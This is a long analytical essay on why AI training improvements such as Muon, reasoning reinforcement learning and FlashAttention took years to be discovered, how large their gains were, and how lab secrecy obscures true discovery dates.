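The contest can't show whether a method works for models a thousand times larger. It is also better at selecting ideas than at producing them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents compete in about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ones and needed new records set by people to keep improving.

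### Forerunners since 2015

Nearly every part of Muon existed before 2024. Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, using a slower method and no momentum. The Newton–Schulz method that Muon uses dates from around 1970.

The best-known forerunner is Shampoo, an optimizer that Gupta, Koren and Singer published in 2018. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built up from past gradients. If it uses only the current gradient G, whose directions are the matrices U and V and whose strengths are S, the update becomes

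(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) × G × (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = U S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ

The strengths cancel, leaving the orthogonalized gradient. In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues combined orthogonalizing with momentum in the opposite order from Muon, but well-tuned ordinary momentum beat their method in their tests. In September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse pointed out the simplified form of Shampoo and recommended Newton–Schulz for computing it. Muon, to which Bernstein contributed, set its record the next month.

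A researcher could therefore have built Muon in 2018. How serious the six-year delay was depends on how much it would have saved.

### How large is Muon's advantage?

Moonshot AI quickly tried Muon at larger scale. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how the company added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and adjusted the size of the updates in each grid. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Within a year of the contest record, Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip to train its main model, Kimi K2.

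Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much smaller advantage. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that improved the loss, until none did. They ran the full search on smaller models and used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

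Wen and colleagues first showed that the usual comparison was weak. Many papers had taken AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate for a model of 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because each has its own best values. Loss curves from partway through a run can also mislead, since the optimizers' ranking often changes as the learning rate falls toward the end. Wen and colleagues fault Moonshot's study on both of these points.

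No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and similar methods did best, but their speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests, and AdamW averaged 67.2%. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Other studies disagree, as the table shows. It gives the training AdamW needs for each unit that Muon needs.

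| Study | AdamW's requirement |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | about 2 |
| *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) | 1.9–2.1 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) | 1.1–1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.3–1.4 for the smallest models, 1.1 for the largest |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) | 1.55 |

The second study copied AdamW's settings to Muon, so a poorly tuned AdamW could explain some of its result. The last study trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 810 million active parameters and found no sign that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. But Semenov and colleagues found that two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to batch size, because Semenov's group trained its smaller models with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, and noise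 matters more in small batches.

Unequal tuning remains a problem in comparisons between versions of Muon. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) retested a variant that changes the weight decay during training. With shared settings, ordinary Muon seemed to need 1.52 times as much compute as the variant, but only 1.03 times as much after she tuned both. The variant's remaining advantage grew with model size, though her largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

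Adoption suggests that Muon helps large models. Nvidia notes that developers used it for Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-5, and PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, now includes it. But no developer has published an equally tuned comparison at that scale. A 1.1-fold gain would have cut about $500,000 from the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run, which is enough to justify switching but far less than a threefold gain in equivalent compute. If Wen and colleagues are roughly right, Muon could have been found long ago and was missed partly because the gain was small. Muon would then fit the view that discovery takes its normal time better than FlashAttention does.

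### Why hardware utilization has stayed level

Engineers also judge a training program by its utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for operations the model needs. This share has changed little despite FlashAttention and much other work on making training faster.

| Year | Model or system | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 V100 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | about 6,000 TPUs (Google's own chips) | 46% |
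| 2024 | MegaScale | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

Peak chip speed has risen quickly. An A100 can do about 300 trillion operations per second, an H100 about 1,000 trillion and a Blackwell B200 2,250 trillion. A program that maintains 40% utilization does more than seven times as much useful work per second on a B200 as on an A100. Memory and the connections between chips have improved more slowly, so an unchanged program would use a smaller share of each new chip's peak speed.

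Training runs have also spread over many more chips, which must exchange results and wait for one another. The 2019 figure comes from a single chip with no such delays, so keeping 32,000 chips at 39% is a considerable improvement. Mixture-of-experts models require even more communication, as DeepSeek found with V3.

Any one speedup also affects only part of the work. If attention takes 30% of a training step and becomes three times as fast, the whole step takes 20% less time. Muon reduces the number of training steps without making the chips busier, so it doesn't raise utilization. Flat utilization therefore doesn't mean this work failed. Fuller use of each chip has cut the cost of training by less than a factor of two since 2019, so the savings have come mainly from faster chips and from methods that need less arithmetic.

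## Would the ideas have worked earlier? Dependence on expensive models

Researchers had published nearly all of Muon's parts by 2018, and the neural networks of that time could have used them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is harder to judge, because it starts from a base model, and the base models of 2022 were much weaker than DeepSeek-V3. An idea is overlooked only if it could already have worked, so the 30 months between STaR and OpenAI's o1 are hard to interpret without knowing when the method could first have worked.

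Researchers can check directly whether an idea would have worked earlier by running a backdating test. They apply the idea to a model from the earlier period, using only the data and hardware of that time, and see whether the model improves. If it does, people could have had the gain sooner; otherwise, the idea became feasible later than it seemed. Without such a test, people can excuse any delay by saying the models weren't ready, because models are nearly always better at the time of a discovery than they were a year before.

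### Why nobody did it in 2022

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, asked why progress toward models like o1 had been so slow. OpenAI could apparently have trained GPT-3.5 on checked answers in 2022 or early 2023 and built the result into GPT-4. The idea seemed obvious to anyone who knew about learning from human preferences and had seen "Let's think step by step", and Ruthenis remembered many discussions of it at the time. If OpenAI was too busy, DeepMind or one of the many startups could have tried it.

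There are four plausible explanations for why the ideas didn't come earlier: the base models were too weak, the method is harder to engineer than it looks, the people with enough computing power were working on other things, or industrial research is slower than outsiders think.

The cost would have been manageable, though Ruthenis also wondered whether nobody had the money. R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions, at about 4,000 tokens each, come to 21 billion tokens. At 10N operations per token, the same amount of training on GPT-3 would have taken 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 12% of its pretraining compute. That would have cost roughly $500,000 at the price assumed earlier for GPT-3, and perhaps several million after allowing for the inefficiency of generating text. Length was a more serious obstacle, because GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time and so could not have written a typical R1-Zero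 solution.

The engineering explanation has some support. Ruthenis guessed that the obvious approach fails without some unknown trick. Someone replied that when a simple idea does worse than the baseline, the researcher often can't tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a subtle bug. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a bug of this kind in all five of the public PPO programs it checked. The programs divided each solution's loss by its length. If two wrong solutions get the same penalty, each token in a 4,000-token solution is pushed down only a quarter as hard as each token in a 1,000-token one, so training favors long wrong answers. GRPO has the same flaw, which may explain part of the growth in length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

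Yet training worked despite the flaw, and several teams got good results within weeks of R1's release. Unlike a team in 2022, they had strong base models and knew that success was possible.

Distraction can explain OpenAI's delay better than everyone else's. Published work on step-by-step checking shows that some well-funded researchers were working on mathematical reasoning in those years and chose a more complicated method. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on post-training, says reinforcement learning works now because the tools have become stable and the base models are good enough. Researchers have tested the claim about base models in some detail.

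### Habits a model needs before training starts

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, to play the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 PPO updates, with four attempts at each problem. After about 30 updates, Qwen began to write much longer solutions and improve quickly. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama at 30%.

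The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely abandoned a failing approach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in a successful solution.

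To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama some extra training before the reinforcement learning.

| Extra training for Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Blank reasoning, some of it as long as real solutions | 30–35% |
| Solutions that show the habits | As good as Qwen, or better |
| Solutions that show the habits but reach wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |
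| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Similar text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

The web text came to only 8.3 million tokens. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $2 at the GPT-3 price, although the researchers also used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to select and rewrite the documents. An unsuitable base model can therefore be cheap to repair. A team in 2022 could have written such examples by hand if it had known which habits to add. But this Llama model was from 2024, and the same repair might not have been enough for an older one.

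The model's existing knowledge also matters. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama 3.2's scores on mathematics tests until they had trained it further on mathematical text.

They also ran V3's base model, from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems. Even without reinforcement learning, some of its solutions contained phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero therefore inherited its famous "aha moment" from the base model and produced such phrases more often. Its solutions were not necessarily more accurate when they contained these reflections.

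Developers now prepare for this stage deliberately. Microsoft AI (2026) reports putting extra science, mathematics and code into the later part of MAI-Thinking-1's training on text to give reinforcement learning a strong foundation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, a weak base model might have been enough in 2022. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model sets the limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt solves it within k attempts with probability

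1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose there are two problems, and training makes a model much better at one of them and unable to solve the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models from the Qwen and Llama families. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but on the mathematics tests the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters beat its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

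Lucky guesses could produce such a result, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check, the researchers read each model's solutions to the grade-school problems it had solved, but less than 5% of the time. There were 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

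Other researchers reject the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is one reply, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a suitable sequence of problems extends a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Another objection is that the training runs were too short. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. They partly accept this point, since they restrict their claim to current methods and name longer training as one way to get past the limit.

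The measure also becomes less meaningful as k, the number of attempts, grows. With enough attempts, even random text would contain a correct proof. Hardly anyone would say that a base model could already win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad if it needed a billion attempts. Yue and colleagues used between 128 and about a thousand attempts, a practical number, so their result holds for problems of moderate difficulty. It is weaker evidence about the hardest problems that the best models of 2026 can solve after far more training.

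### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the DeepSeek researchers who introduced GRPO, found strange evidence that the base model matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with a series of rewards, each less related to the right answer than the last. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

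| What earned the reward | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved the scores was already in the model. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the limit that GRPO places on each update. This limit tends to favor what the model was already likely to do, even when the rewards are noise. Before the training, Qwen wrote a short computer program as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the program. After the training, it wrote one in over 90%.

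Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* attributes much of the gain to this habit, but it appears to explain only about half. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. If every answer had used code and nothing else had changed, the score would have risen to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

Memorization may explain some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to Qwen having seen test problems in pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how the training may activate memorized shortcuts. On AIME problems written after the models' training data ended, the rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies random rewards,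 reports no overlap between its training problems and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It attributes the effect mainly to the limit on updates, which changes the randomness of the model's answers.

Before training, the prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five mathematics tests. It averaged 38.2% when it saw only the question, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. If a team starts from that template and trains the model to 38%, the training has only recovered the score the model already got without the template.

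Random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama and Ai2's OLMo, and often made them worse. Most of the cheap replications of early 2025, including TinyZero, *DAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from Qwen models, so they show how well the recipe works on a model unusually ready for it. A researcher who tried the recipe in 2022 might have gotten a result closer to Llama's in the Countdown experiment, and reasonably dropped the idea.

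### The nearest thing to a backdating test

All the ready-made base models in these experiments date from 2024, so the results don't show whether the ideas would have worked on earlier models. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers saved copies of a model at several points during pretraining and applied reinforcement learning to the unfinished copies. On grade-school mathematics, this worked as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions, and as well as doing both, although early reinforcement learning struggled in other respects. An unfinished copy, like an older model, has had less training, but it may have learned from newer text that contains more worked reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show what a 2022 model would have done.

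Experiments from the time are better evidence. STaR and DeepMind's study of final answers both used models from 2022 or earlier, and such models could learn plenty from grade-school problems. With worked steps, Google's LaMDA solved 14.3% of the GSM8K problems. If it had that chance of solving any problem on each attempt, it would fail all of 16 attempts on only 8.5% of the problems. The true share would be higher because some problems are much harder than others. However, Gandhi and colleagues note that the older methods stopped improving after a few rounds and found few good ways to use longer reasoning.

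By May 2023, OpenAI had a language model that would have earned rewards on most of a set of harder problems from competitions. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published that month, reports that OpenAI's system solved 78% of them. The system's reward model only chose among the language model's own attempts, so at least one attempt at each solved problem must have been correct.

That suggests the recipe may have been feasible at OpenAI by May 2023, though the model might have lacked the right habits or been unable to write long enough solutions. The lag from then to the release of o1 is 16 months, about half the 30 months from STaR. But OpenAI had the model before it published the paper, so the recipe could have been feasible earlier, which would make the lag longer. It became feasible later for companies without a model of that quality.

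It would be cheap to test directly whether an idea would have worked on older models. Meta's first LLaMA models, from early 2023, are still available, and TinyZero's experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model cost $30. The researcher would have to use only problems and examples available at the time, and try several model sizes, because the largest laboratories had better models than they released. A success would still somewhat overstate what was possible at the time, since the person running the test now knows which settings work.

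### How much of a cheap idea is the spending behind it?

R1-Zero's training run cost about $202,000, but it started from a model whose final training run alone cost $5.576 million. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Amodei as saying that people scaled models up first because the earlier ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

If so, heavy spending can create opportunities for cheap discoveries as well as use them up. Each more expensive base model makes some ideas workable for the first time, and the first person to try one of them gets a large gain for very little money. The discovery then looks cheap partly because its price leaves out the cost of the base model, which someone else has already paid. The time between an idea becoming workable and someone finding it is also shorter than the publication dates suggest, which weakens the criticism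 that developers ignored something obvious.

This defense covers only some of the ideas, as the table shows.

| Idea | What had to exist first | Did it need a large model? |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | The running softmax, published in 2018 | No, its developers tested it on GPT-2 |
| Muon | Shampoo and older mathematics, by 2018 | No |
| Direct preference optimization | A model like GPT-2 and data on preferences | No |
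| Better balance of model size and data | Small training runs | Not to find the error, but the savings were small until models were large |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | A model about as large as GPT-3 | Yes, small models often got worse |
| Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples | A base model that already had the knowledge | Yes, or a small one with a great deal of pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A base model that sometimes succeeds and checks its work | A strong one, though not always a large one |

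The first three ideas could have come years earlier, and weak models don't explain the delay. The best explanations are that the gain was small, as with Muon, or that few people had the right combination of skills, as with FlashAttention. For the ideas that did depend on a strong model, the lack of one explains only the delay before it existed. GPT-3 could reason step by step as soon as OpenAI finished it, but researchers took another 20 months to publish a general demonstration.

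## When the laboratories knew: unpublished ideas and true discovery dates

Part of the 20-month gap between GPT-3 and the general demonstration of step-by-step reasoning was a delay in publishing, because at least one laboratory already knew the technique. In an October 2024 talk, recorded as OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo reused slides from one of his first research meetings at the company in 2021. One problem was about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it worked out 203 and 119 and correctly answered 322. He had tried "think step by step" at least four months before Kojima and colleagues published almost the same phrase.

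Christiano's argument is about what the best-informed developer knows, but outsiders usually have only publication dates. The slides show how long a developer can know about an idea before anyone publishes it. Even so, Parascandolo said he had joined about three years before the talk, so the slides probably date from the second half of 2021. OpenAI may therefore still have missed the gain for a year after it finished GPT-3.

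### Bounding a date from both sides

Outsiders can rarely find the exact date of an unpublished discovery, but they can often put limits on it. The discovery happened no later than the first reliable sign that somebody had the idea working. The earliest possible date is harder to determine, because a company seldom announces what it doesn't know. The best evidence is an expensive decision that would have made no sense if the company had known about the idea. For example, DeepMind would hardly have trained Gopher on so little text if it had known what Chinchilla later showed, so it probably learned this after committing to Gopher.

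If an idea became feasible at date F, and somebody found it between dates E and L, then

E − F ≤ discovery lag ≤ L − F.

If E comes before F, the lower limit is zero. The table ranks the evidence for these dates from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal documents | What somebody knew at a particular time | The company chooses which ones to show, and an early note may record a hope instead of a result |
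| Court filings and testimony | The same, with penalties for lying | Lawyers select what helps their side, and courts may seal trade secrets |
| Behavior of released models | That an ability existed by the release date | Different methods can produce the same behavior |
| Staff statements | The order of events and the reasons for decisions | People remember selectively, want credit and protect their employer |
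| Press leaks | That people were talking about a project by a certain date | Sources may misunderstand the work or exaggerate it |

Hindsight can't change the date of a leak, which is one advantage leaks have over interviews given after a successful release. Court evidence is useful only if somebody asks when a training method first worked. The Information's headline on one OpenAI founder's deposition was about merger talks with Anthropic and internal disputes. Lawyers in a dispute over who controls a company have little reason to ask about discovery dates, though they would in a case about stolen methods.

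### OpenAI's path to o1

OpenAI's researchers wanted something like o1 long before they could build it. Parascandolo recalled that prompted reasoning was unreliable and couldn't continue for long, and that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little text to learn from. Many hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning, but nobody had yet made it work, so this hope doesn't count as a discovery.

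In May 2023, OpenAI published a paper that used 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. Later that year, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* argued that a company still hiring people to check solutions had probably not found an automatic substitute, so any breakthrough must have come in the months after. The inference is sensible but not certain, because OpenAI collected the labels before publishing and another team could have been ahead.

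Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that beat the best human players, announced in June 2023 that he would look for a general version of the methods that let game programs think before they act. After o1's release, he and two colleagues described the project on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that much of the earlier research had failed. The team had discussed at length how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach. Then, as a baseline, they let a model think for longer, and it began to do both without a special mechanism.

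Hunter Lightman, the lead author of the paper on step labels, had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics. He said the new method beat all the specialized systems the team had built, and that he changed his mind about it when he read a solution in which the model stopped, wrote that it was wrong and went back. He recalled that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the results improved each time they did. Even at the laboratory that found the simple method first, researchers had tried elaborate systems before it.

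The podcast gives no date for these events. TubeGraph, an automatic summary of an interview with Brown (apparently Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*, 2024), puts the change at around October 2023. An automatic summary is a poor source for a date, but a remark by Sam Altman points to the same period. At a summit in San Francisco on November 16, 2023, he said he had seen OpenAI push the frontier of discovery forward four times, most recently "in the last couple weeks". He didn't say what he had seen.

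The board fired Altman the next day, and he returned within a week. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had warned the board about a powerful discovery. It also reported that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. The Information reported that the model could solve math problems it hadn't seen before.

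Parts of the story are doubtful. Reuters had not seen the letter, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, a source told The Verge that the board never received one. A press report quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter* cites insiders who doubted that the work was such a great breakthrough. Disputes about the letter and the importance of the work give little reason to doubt that the project existed.

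The reported ability is also puzzling, because Reuters' source said Q* did mathematics only at the level of grade-school students, while OpenAI's system from May had already solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. The source may have been describing a small early experiment, or the advance may have been in how the model learned, so the leak is better evidence of when the project existed than of what the researchers had found.

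Outsiders guessed a method that was wrong, or at least more complicated than the one the team later described. Understanding AI predicted a language model combined with the kind of search used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Even after the release, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* described the model as doing an online search for the user. A model that writes down one approach, rejects it and tries another looks much like a program that searches, so its behavior alone can't show whether it is one.

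There is good evidence that Q* and o1 belong to the same line of work. Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed Jerry Tworek when he left OpenAI in January 2026, says he worked on Q* before the company renamed it Strawberry and then o1. OpenAI credits Tworek with leading the o1 research overall. It released o1 on September 12, 2024 (Metz, 2024).

| Date | Evidence | Bearing on the discovery date |
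|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes work based on human step labels | The recipe probably did not work yet |
| June 2023 | Brown announces his research plans | By his account, the key result came after he joined |
| October 2023 | Summary of Brown's interview | Most likely date |
| November 2023 | Reports of Q* | Probable latest date |
| September 2024 | Release of o1 | Certain latest date |

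The best estimate is therefore that OpenAI made the discovery between June and November 2023. Without the leaks and the later recollections, we can be sure only that it had happened by September 2024.

The discovery lag also depends on when the recipe became feasible. The system that solved 78% of the competition problems was built on GPT-4, which OpenAI said at its release had finished training in August 2022. The recipe may have been feasible from that month if GPT-4 already showed the behaviors that this kind of training strengthens.

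| Starting point | To discovery, June–November 2023 | To o1's release | To publication of R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STaR*, March 2022 | 15–20 months | 30 months | 34 months |
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | 10–15 months | 25 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI's 78% result, May 2023 | 1–6 months | 16 months | 20 months |

Going by the last two rows, OpenAI took 1 to 15 months to find the recipe, while outsiders waited 20 to 29 months to read about a similar method. Secrecy doesn't explain all of the difference. Brown and Lightman both stressed how much engineering it takes to turn a simple idea into a very large training run, so some of the ten months or more before the release went into development.

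### What "independently" means

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the large laboratories already knew what R1-Zero showed. OpenAI, at least, claims to have known some of it. In January 2025, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that had led OpenAI to o1.

Chen's statement suggests that the two companies' methods are similar, but he didn't say which ideas they shared or when OpenAI had found them. He also had an interest in claiming priority while R1 was getting so much attention. "Independently" can mean only that DeepSeek worked without OpenAI's unpublished recipe. It still had o1 as a hint, which made its search much less risky. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a capable team could find the method quickly once it knew there was something to find, but much weaker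 evidence of how long a team without that hint would have needed.

### Efficiency leaves fewer traces

Outsiders can see a new ability in a released model, but they may see no sign that a laboratory found a cheaper way to train an equally good one.

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that both American and Chinese laboratories would soon use DeepSeek-V3's efficiency methods, "to the extent that" American ones had not already discovered them. He does not say how many they had already discovered, so it could be all of them or none. He also says that every frontier company regularly finds ways to make training more efficient, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. If he is right, many gains have gone unpublished, including some that would easily count as high-impact. He gives no examples, so nobody outside these companies can check his claim.

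The leading American laboratories probably already had some of DeepSeek's methods but not others. According to Patel and colleagues, they had 8-bit training but not compressed attention. Amodei also singled out V3's handling of the key-value cache and its extension of the mixture of experts as particularly innovative. He was a competitor trying to play down the model, so his company probably had nothing clearly better than the parts he praised.

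GPT-4 is harder to assess because OpenAI left the model's size, design, training compute, data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Any method used in GPT-4's pretraining must date from August 2022 or earlier, but outsiders don't know which methods those were. Prices offer only a rough clue. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months after GPT-4's release, at about a tenth of the price. Better methods could explain much of that price drop, but so could newer chips, a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

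These gaps don't prove that the laboratories had every idea early. One could explain away any late discovery by saying that the laboratories probably knew already, so that claim should count only when there is evidence for it. In some cases the evidence suggests they didn't know, as when several companies made models that were too large for their data.

### From open papers to embargoes

OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, training data and compute in 2020, so the GPT-4 report was a sharp change. Competition was also one reason the company hid o1's reasoning from users. Brown said the decision was not contentious and compared it to keeping a model's parameters private.

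Google DeepMind, which had published the Chinchilla study, also became more restrictive. In spring 2025, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mention a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad.

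Disclosure about released products has also declined. At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later.

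These restrictions on publishing distort comparisons over time. Suppose researchers needed 12 months to find one idea in 2018 and 6 months to find another in 2025. If the first group published at once and the second had to wait 6 months, both ideas would appear to have taken 12 months to find, and an outsider would not see that discovery had become twice as fast.

### Paying for the same idea several times

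Because laboratories can keep discoveries secret, the public lag is an upper limit on the discovery lag. Secrecy also keeps useful ideas from spreading. In the earlier example, finding one working idea took fifty tests at $100,000 each. Suppose five laboratories want that idea. The table shows their total cost, assuming that a laboratory needs one test if it has the recipe and ten if it knows only that the idea works.

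| What the first laboratory reveals | Total cost for all five |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 million |
| That the idea works | $9 million |
| The full recipe | $5.4 million |

OpenAI's release of o1 was close to the middle case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares it to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once someone had shown it was possible. Secrets also leak when researchers gossip or change employers, so few companies have to search without hints.

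Epoch AI points out that even a competitor that learns a method immediately may need about three months for a new training run. This delay matters less for a cheap post-training idea. R1-Zero's training, for example, took only about eight days. A competitor with a strong base model spends most of its time working out what to do, so keeping the method secret can delay it far longer than the training does.

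Secrecy also hides duplicate discoveries, which would be evidence that ideas don't stay undiscovered for long. In January 2025, a month before Anthropic released its first model with extended thinking, Amodei listed the company among those that had found reinforcement learning on chains of thought to work well. He didn't say whether Anthropic had found this before o1 appeared. If it had, the public record is missing an independent discovery, and the idea looks more neglected than it was.

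Companies still have a reason to accept this waste. A laboratory that expects its competitors to copy a method at once has less to gain from searching for it, so secrecy can make it worthwhile to do research that nobody would otherwise do. For five laboratories that each spend billions of dollars a year, $25 million is little to spend on an advantage that may last several months.

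## Whether cheap discoveries are becoming rarer

If Christiano is right, large gains that cost little to find should become rarer as spending rises. Secrecy makes this hard to check, but outsiders can trace the ideas used in open models. There is also a public record of every improvement in Jordan's NanoGPT contest since 2024.

### What would have to be counted

A proper test needs three figures for each year: how many cheap ideas people found, how large a compute-equivalent gain each one brought, and what share of all progress they made up. Gains multiply, so the share has to use logarithms:

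share = Σ ln(gain from each cheap idea) / ln(total gain)

Cheap discoveries can become a smaller share of progress without becoming rarer. If efficiency triples in a year and two cheap ideas contribute gains of 1.5x and 1.2x, or 1.8x together, their share is ln 1.8 / ln 3, or just over half. If total progress later speeds up to tenfold a year and cheap ideas still contribute 1.8x, their share falls to about a quarter.

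The main distortion is that recent ideas have had less time to be proven. Suppose every year brings 4 cheap ideas that will eventually prove important, and that proving each one takes two years on average, with the same chance every month. Someone counting at the end of 2026 would find about 3.7 proven ideas from 2021, 3.3 from 2023, 2.1 from 2025 and 0.9 from 2026. The count falls by three quarters even though the supply is constant. As with discovery lags, a fair count has to give every year's ideas the same time, say two years from publication, so it could not yet include 2025 or 2026.

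### Thirty-six innovations and what they cost

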